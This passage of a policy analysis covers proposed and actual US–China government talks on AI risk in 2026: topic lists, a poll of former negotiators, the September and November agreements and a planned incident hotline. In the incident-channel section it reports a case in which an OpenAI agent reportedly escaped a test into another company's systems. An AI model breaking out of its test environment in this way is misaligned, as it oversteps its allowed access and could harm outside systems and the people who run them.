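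Guest and Williams also raise a doubt about keeping AI from non-state actors. They note that Beijing worries about misuse by criminals and terrorists, but its Global AI Governance Initiative calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI. The doubt has grown since 2024 because almost all Chinese models are now open, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, and anyone can download an open model, including a criminal group. Talks about non-state actors would therefore soon turn to whether companies should release their most capable models openly, and open release is central to China's commercial strategy.

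### Asking the people who have been in the room

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and fellow at the research organisation GovAI, took a more direct approach and polled thirteen people with experience of US–China talks. The newsletter ChinaTalk published the results before the Trump–Xi summit planned for September 2026. Seven of the respondents were former US officials who had joined official dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six were involved in Track II talks or AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks could lead to meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

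Four topics led on feasibility and value combined:

- the risk that current or near-future models could enable chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The first three topics are close to what Siddiqui and his co-authors recommend for governments. This is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because Kimmel took some of the twelve topics from their report. The poll is better evidence of which of their ideas experienced people prefer than of whether the report omits something.

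The two groups broadly agreed on which topics were valuable but disagreed on which were feasible. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility, nuclear risk and using new AI models to close vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The former officials have seen many talks fail, so their pessimism deserves some weight, though they may be judging a new subject by old disputes. The Track II participants know more about the subject but may be too optimistic about the kind of meetings they take part in.

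Neither of the former officials' choices fits well with the report's recommendations. Nuclear risk is not among the four. Repairing software with AI is an example of using AI for safety, which the authors assigned to Track II. The former officials, however, thought governments had a reasonable chance of making progress on such repairs, though Kimmel cautions that a statement of principles would be easier than the close cooperation the repairs require.

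With so few respondents, small differences between topics mean little. If one of the seven former officials had rated a topic one point higher, the group's average would have risen by 0.14 points. In the six-person Track II group, it would have risen by 0.17. Kimmel recruited participants through professional contacts and referrals, and all the former officials were American, so the feasibility ratings are weak evidence of what Chinese officials would accept.

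### Lists from Tsinghua University

In January 2024, the Chinese scholars Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University published their own list of topics, available in English as CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They suggested that the two countries base talks on their existing documents on standards, law and governance, which anticipated part of the later report's method. They saw more room for consensus on problems such as crime and terrorism than on military matters. Their topics included sharing experience of domestic governance, methods and standards for identifying AI-generated video and text, and joint work against criminals and terrorists.

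They also wanted the two countries to avoid misusing export controls, a topic that American authors usually keep off the agenda. The sensitivity test therefore depends heavily on who applies it. An American author may leave out export controls to protect the talks, even if a Chinese official sees them as the main reason to attend.

Wang and Zhu were less accurate about what would be difficult. They doubted that the major AI powers could soon agree on arms control issues linked to AI and strategic weapons, and noted that Washington had just removed a passage on human control of nuclear launches from its own declaration on military AI. Ten months later, Biden and Xi endorsed the principle of human control. Their statement fell well short of arms control, but it concerned the area the two scholars had considered less promising.

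In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, sorts possible topics by type of risk. She considers misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising area, starting with cyber and biological risks. The two governments could, for example, agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect, or draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For malfunctions of advanced systems, she suggests a joint technical group to compare evaluation methods, pre-release testing and risk classifications. She expects the effects of AI on children, jobs and education to be the least politically sensitive topic, and so an easy place to show goodwill.

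Xiao treats the compatibility of provenance and watermarking systems as a matter for governments, while Siddiqui and his co-authors leave provenance to industry. Her approach may suit China better because the state there plays a large part in setting rules for online content. American technology companies would probably prefer to keep the work in an industry group.

The methods agree most about non-state actors and least about subjects closer to military or economic competition.

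| Topic | Siddiqui and colleagues | Guest and Williams | Kimmel's poll | Tsinghua scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Recommended for governments | Lower risk if talks avoid exploitable details | Among the top four | On both lists |
| Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Recommended for governments | Technical details too risky to share | Related weapons threats among the top four | Xiao lists evaluation methods in general |
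| Identifying AI-generated content | Recommended for industry | Not listed | Not among the top four | On both lists |
| AI and nuclear weapons | Not recommended | Not listed | Among the top four | Wang and Zhu doubtful about arms control |
| Export controls | Not recommended | Controls on China left out of scope | Kimmel would leave them to economic talks | Wang and Zhu want to discuss misuse |

### Whether to seek limits on AI development

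All these lists leave open what the talks are for. McGuire wants them to lead eventually to an agreement that limits what both countries do with AI, but he thinks an effective agreement is not yet possible. He thinks China will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up, and that Washington could not verify a Chinese promise. In 2026 he estimated that China was eight months behind. He argues that tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, which would give Beijing a reason to accept limits on its own AI in exchange for even modest limits on more powerful American systems. Until then he would allow a narrow dialogue on safety that does not cover export controls.

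MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the talks should be regular meetings of technical experts from both governments, not a negotiation. The experts would exchange best practices on a short list of risks: cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would compare ways of testing models before release and keeping them under control afterwards. Neither country would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 nuclear statement as a model because each government already favoured human control for its own reasons, and the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it.

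MacCarthy and Schonander overstate their disagreement with McGuire by presenting limits as his goal for the current dialogue. He writes that President Trump should not seek an agreement yet, only the conditions that would make one possible. Both sides want narrow talks that exclude export controls, but they differ over whether limits should be the eventual purpose. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using safety talks to restrain Chinese AI, and would also exclude pressure over open-source models and over Chinese access to American models.

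Other American writers also favour talks without commitments. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street, warns that dialogue can drift into binding limits that hurt whichever country honours them. The Carnegie Endowment argued in July 2026 that the most important decisions will be made inside each country, but contact can still make systems safer and show each side what precautions the other is taking.

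Which approach is right depends on the kind of risk. Suppose that a precaution costs a country c and brings it a benefit b, and that it gains a further benefit s if the other country takes the same precaution. It will act alone whenever b is greater than c. An exchange of best practices works well in such cases, because it can reveal benefits that a government had overlooked or make the precaution cheaper. The harder cases are those in which

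b < c < b + s

Some precautions would leave both countries better off if both took them than if neither did, but each country would do better still by leaving them to the other. Delaying a powerful new model while a rival continues may present this problem, which better information alone will not solve. Testing a model for errors that could shut down a country's own power grid is probably an easy case.

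Domestic documents mostly record precautions that a country is willing to take whatever its rival does. Researchers who look for overlap between two countries' documents will therefore tend to find topics that suit the exchange MacCarthy and Schonander want, and to miss topics that would need the kind of agreement McGuire hopes for.

Research on verification could serve both approaches. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods that would let one country confirm a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, while learning little else. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The AI methods are at an early stage and carry risks, since an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner could build a way to cheat into the tools. They suggest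 developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. The two countries could begin this work without accepting any limit on their AI. Without it, McGuire's objection that nobody could check an agreement would remain.

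## What official and unofficial talks have taken up

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have said little publicly about what their officials discussed, and much of the available detail comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### From Bletchley to Beijing

Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023, along with more than two dozen others. The signatories recognised that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm and promised, in general terms, to cooperate. The Geneva talks followed in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this understanding.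 That may overstate their role, since neither government needed persuading.

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman named no topics. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had not formally announced the talks by then, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed them in interviews.

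Bessent was much more specific than the Chinese ministry. He said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation in September and that the agenda was still open.

### The September agreement

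The first exchange took place on the weekend of 19 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations between the two countries. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier, outside that mechanism. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used the weekend's meetings to work on a channel for AI incidents.

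The setting has advantages because trade officials from the two countries already meet often and have the attention of both presidents. But they also negotiate tariffs, so either side can easily link AI safety to an unrelated demand. Siddiqui and colleagues had tried to avoid such links when they chose their topics.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Late on 25 September, the White House released its list of results in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, published its own version the next day in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the fact sheet.

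| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Status | "Established" | Agreed to establish |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November" |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |

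The American and Chinese versions agree on almost everything except the name. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so the American title could suggest talks about machines that do not exist yet. But Trump uses the term for AI in general because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both countries had agreed to use his term, but Xinhua kept the usual one.

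Neither version mentions non-state actors or model testing. The closest Chinese statement is in Beijing's account of the leaders' talks, summarised by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*. According to that account, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Misuse could mean terrorism, but it could equally mean something Beijing accuses a foreign company or government of doing.

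Lack of time may explain why the texts are so thin. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two countries would turn to specific issues in November. The account's article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three likely issues: a common way to define and grade serious risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries.

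### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR), a non-profit organisation in New York, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the next stage. He expected the two governments to share their best methods for testing new models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

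Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". He later told NBC News that he and Xi both saw guardrails, at least minimal ones, as a good thing. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (B.T., 2026, *Trump*, a Danish report based on Reuters).

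The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne published the Reuters report of the interview as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The first commitment would cover a program that decides which supply truck leaves a base first, while the second would let armies automate many smaller operations, including some lethal ones. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no military agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The 2024 nuclear statement covers less but is firmer, because both governments published it in nearly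 the same words.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month, and news coverage up to early December does not mention a separate meeting of officials. The two governments may regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. The Korean news agency Yonhap interpreted the American announcement that way in September, and the phrase "by November" allows that reading. Xinhua's phrase, "the next round", sounds more like another meeting of delegations.

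Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to address import duties and the future of the tariff truce there, and does not mention AI among the unresolved issues.

### What became of the four recommendations

Officials have come closest to the first recommendation, which calls for government talks on testing dangerous capabilities and keeping them from non-state actors. Bessent named non-state actors as the purpose of the talks in May and testing as a topic in November. But both statements describe what he hoped to discuss, and neither government has announced sharing a test method or agreeing on a measure against proliferation. In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

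There is no evidence that the report influenced this agenda. Wang and Zhu had suggested joint work against criminals and terrorists a year before the report came out, and American officials had their own reasons to worry about both subjects.

The second recommendation was to work on technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing. Some of this work was already under way. The International Organization for Standardization has run a committee on AI since 2017, jointly with its counterpart for electrical standards. The American and Chinese national standards bodies both belong to it, and the American one provides its secretariat. Engineers from the two countries can therefore work on the same texts without a new diplomatic agreement. The September announcement added nothing to this. Xi called for shared technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July (EconoTimes,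 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), but he was addressing the world in general.

On content provenance, China has relied on law more than on the industry talks that Siddiqui and colleagues recommended. Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required two kinds of label on AI-generated content. One kind can be seen or heard by users, and the other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the company that provided the AI service. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users what they find.

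C2PA's system is voluntary and relies on signed records. The Chinese rules encourage digital watermarks but require only a metadata entry, which is easier to forge. A program that reads one kind of record will not automatically be able to read the other, and China's system is now compulsory, so the case for technical talks is stronger.

Chinese participation in C2PA also predates the report. TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, adopted C2PA's records in May 2024. AI Safety in China reports that Cai Cuihong, a Fudan University scholar, proposed exchanges on provenance and deepfake detection around the time of the Beijing summit. Neither government has put them on the official agenda.

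The report recommended compute thresholds, model registration and the use of AI for safety as topics for Track II. Chinese and Western researchers had already raised model registration at an IDAIS meeting in Venice in September 2024. They asked governments to agree on a minimum set of precautions that included registration and "tripwires", warning signs that would trigger action. Participants at an earlier meeting in Beijing had proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

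These statements are more detailed than anything the governments have signed, partly because the scientists who wrote them do not have to carry them out. The IDAIS statements resemble the report's recommendations, which is unsurprising given Siddiqui's work for IDAIS.

Other unofficial channels overlap more with trade and security. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has worked with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. A month after the Beijing summit, the center published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). A separate dialogue on the digital economy ended in October 2025 with a joint text, available from NCUSCR (2026). The participants discussed AI and considered proposals for more contact between the governments on digital issues. They also discussed chips, which most American lists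 of topics treat as too sensitive.

### The incident channel

The most concrete product of the official talks was an incident channel, which the report had not recommended. It is meant to let each government quickly warn the other when something goes seriously wrong with an AI system. Berkowitz reports that some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

The need for it is clearest with AI agents. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, another American company. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would see an intrusion from the United States and could easily mistake an accident for an attack. Xiao, of the same centre, has warned about this kind of misreading.

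A message through the channel would help only if the receiver had some reason to believe it, because a government that had launched an attack could also call it an accident. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what matters:

odds of accident after the message = odds before × P(message | accident) / P(message | attack)

Suppose a government considers an accident and an attack equally likely before it receives a hotline report of an accident. If the other government would report 80% of accidents but also falsely report 20% of attacks as accidents, the report raises the odds of an accident to 4 to 1. If it would send the report equally often in both cases, the odds don't change. A hotline therefore needs something to deter false reports, such as a joint investigation afterwards.

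Godek and Elmgren propose such a system in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which IAPS published in the run-up to official talks on AI risks. Their standing dialogue would have four functions:

1. to develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
2. to share information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's rules
3. to set procedures for notifying each other of an incident
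4. to consult after an incident and review what happened

A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, which would include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists from military and civilian bodies. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world. The two countries would introduce the structure in phases.

The governments have announced measures that cover parts of the second and third functions, but they have published no shared definition of an incident and no plan for a review. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, outsiders still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's account suggests that people on the Chinese side see the same gaps. It calls for rules on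 which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and on what should happen if a government fails to report one.

Godek and Elmgren base their design on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss the safety of ships and aircraft that encounter each other. They argue that such arrangements last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI channel could close in the same way during a crisis, when both countries would most need it. The September summit may reduce this risk a little, since the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi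 agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

Alerts can also reveal a country's AI capabilities, a drawback that Guest and Williams described for Track II meetings. A government that reports an escaped model reveals that one of its developers has a model able to escape. Unless the two governments agree on reporting thresholds in advance, both will be tempted to report only what the other would soon discover anyway.

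### Obstacles

Chip controls remain the most obvious source of trouble. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the two governments still have to settle how the dialogue relates to these controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The meeting still went ahead, but the controls make it harder for Chinese officials to accept that American concerns about AI are only about safety, particularly when Bessent describes an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

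Some American arguments for the talks may add to the suspicion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who said in July that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument is a sensible way to win support in Washington, where the senators Semafor interviewed in May were divided. James Lankford, a Republican, wanted some international agreement on limits, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted. But the argument also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to send diplomats rather than engineers to the talks.

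Both governments also lack an agency with clear responsibility for the work. Asia Society lists nine American bodies with some relevant expertise or authority, from the NSA to the State Department, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating models, deciding on their release or negotiating with China about them. In China, at least eight bodies share responsibility, including the internet regulator, several ministries and the armed forces. The Treasury now leads for the United States, but the testers work elsewhere, so if the two sides exchange testing methods, Bessent will have to bring in staff from agencies he does not control. His Chinese counterparts will face much the same problem.

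Trump's dislike of international rules limits what the talks can produce. In Shenzhen he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi argued for coordination. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) drew the same contrast. Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The two countries could still set up a hotline or exchange testing methods, since neither requires a global rule, but Trump's position conflicts with the Chinese wish to bring more countries into the discussion.

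China's aims are harder to identify. The Tsinghua commentary criticizes Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to propose most of the items. Cai warns that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments or compliance schemes that Washington defines alone. If Beijing offers no proposals, its delegates may have little to do except object to American ones.
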